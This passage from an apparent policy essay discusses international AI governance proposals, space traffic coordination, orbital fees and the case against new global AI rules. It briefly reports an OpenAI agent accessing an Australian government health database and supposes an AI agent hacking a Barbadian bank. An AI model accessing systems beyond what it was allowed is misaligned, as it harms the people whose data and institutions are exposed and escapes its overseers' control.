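President Emmanuel Macron of France wants to give the declaration more force. He told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept its principles to enter a market, and that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed it. This is the most promising proposal for reaching firms whose own governments won't join, because the EU's AI Act already works similarly. The most likely obstacle is retaliation, such as the tariffs President Trump threatened in 2025 against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American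 companies. A large group of countries could resist that pressure more easily than a single country could, so the proposal's success depends on how many join.

Small countries want duties on companies too. At Bridgetown, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of sale. The switch would help if a model that ran public services began to malfunction. It would do little to stop an attack on a bank, because the agent would probably be running in another country. Barbados is also too small a market to dictate terms, although Caribbean governments could negotiate together.

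Many governments also lack the means to check the AI models they buy. Models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles, so tests in English may miss these problems. Guterres has proposed a global fund to help countries develop their own expertise, and participants at the summit suggested regional pools of AI chips. These measures would let more countries help write standards, even if they had no developers to regulate.

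### Space traffic and orbital limits

Proposals for a space traffic body often take the International Civil Aviation Organization as their model. Its council adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote, and a government that doesn't follow one must tell the others, but the organisation doesn't direct aircraft. A space equivalent could set a common format for sharing planned manoeuvres and decide which satellite should move when two are on course to collide, while operators kept control of their satellites.

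In 2023 Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for coordinating information about objects in orbit and their manoeuvres. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, UN members agreed to discuss new frameworks for space traffic, debris and resources at COPUOS. The main difficulty is that armed forces don't want to disclose where their satellites are going. A traffic body could begin with commercial satellites, which are the majority, and let armed forces choose what to share. That would close a real gap with little burden on anyone, which makes it one of the best proposals in the three fields.

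It would not stop an orbit from filling up. To prevent that, governments would need the separate limits for each altitude that Lewis's results suggest. They could also charge for the use of orbits. The economists Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine estimated in 2020 that an internationally agreed annual fee, rising to about $235,000 per satellite by 2040, would more than quadruple the long-run value of the space industry by reducing collisions.

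Any limit would require governments to decide who gets the places. If they went to whoever came first, SpaceX would have most of them, while equal shares for every country would leave many unused. The ITU has dealt with a similar problem in geostationary orbit by reserving some positions and frequencies for each member. Governments could combine reserved places with permits that expire. The United States would still have to let other countries restrict its companies, and its recent licensing decisions show no sign of that.

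### The case against new international rules

At the Security Council in September 2026, the US government repeated its opposition to global governance of AI and said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the same meeting says that Russia wants each state to decide on its own controls. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that President Trump brought together technology executives that month who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

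National rules are quicker to write and easier to enforce than international ones, but they give foreign victims little say. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia could not have prevented this by regulating its own AI companies.

Opponents of new rules also worry that delaying a model would delay its benefits. Amodei told the same meeting about a molecular discovery that might lead to new gene therapies. The risk of delay is a strong argument against long pauses and slow approvals, but it hardly applies to reporting incidents or sharing test results, which take little time.

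Another concern is that regulation protects the companies that are already ahead, because they can afford the lawyers. Suspicion is reasonable when OpenAI and Anthropic ask for rules that their smaller competitors would also have to follow. Belfield replies that rules for the largest training runs affect only a few companies, and that compliance would be a small part of what those runs cost. But that is true only while the threshold is high. One proposal would monitor any group of chips at least as powerful as 16 H100s, including those in many university laboratories. As dangerous AI becomes cheaper, it will be harder to regulate without burdening everyone else.

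Monitoring could also become surveillance. Some methods avoid this, such as a coded challenge that shows whether a chip is busy but not what it is working on. Enforcing rules about research or training data would expose much more, and a government that controlled the inspectors could use them to look for dissidents or trade secrets. Governments might also stretch "safety" to cover political speech, as some have tried in the cybercrime talks. A treaty could reduce these risks by listing the harms it covers and forbidding inspectors to share anything else, but these safeguards would be weakest in countries without independent courts.

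Finally, rules may reward states that cheat. If one country stopped training larger models while another continued at a hidden site, the honest country could lose its lead without learning why. Current detection methods can't rule this out, so this is a persuasive argument against a complete halt that depends on trust. It is a much weaker argument against duties that benefit a country even if its rivals ignore them, such as protecting its models from theft.
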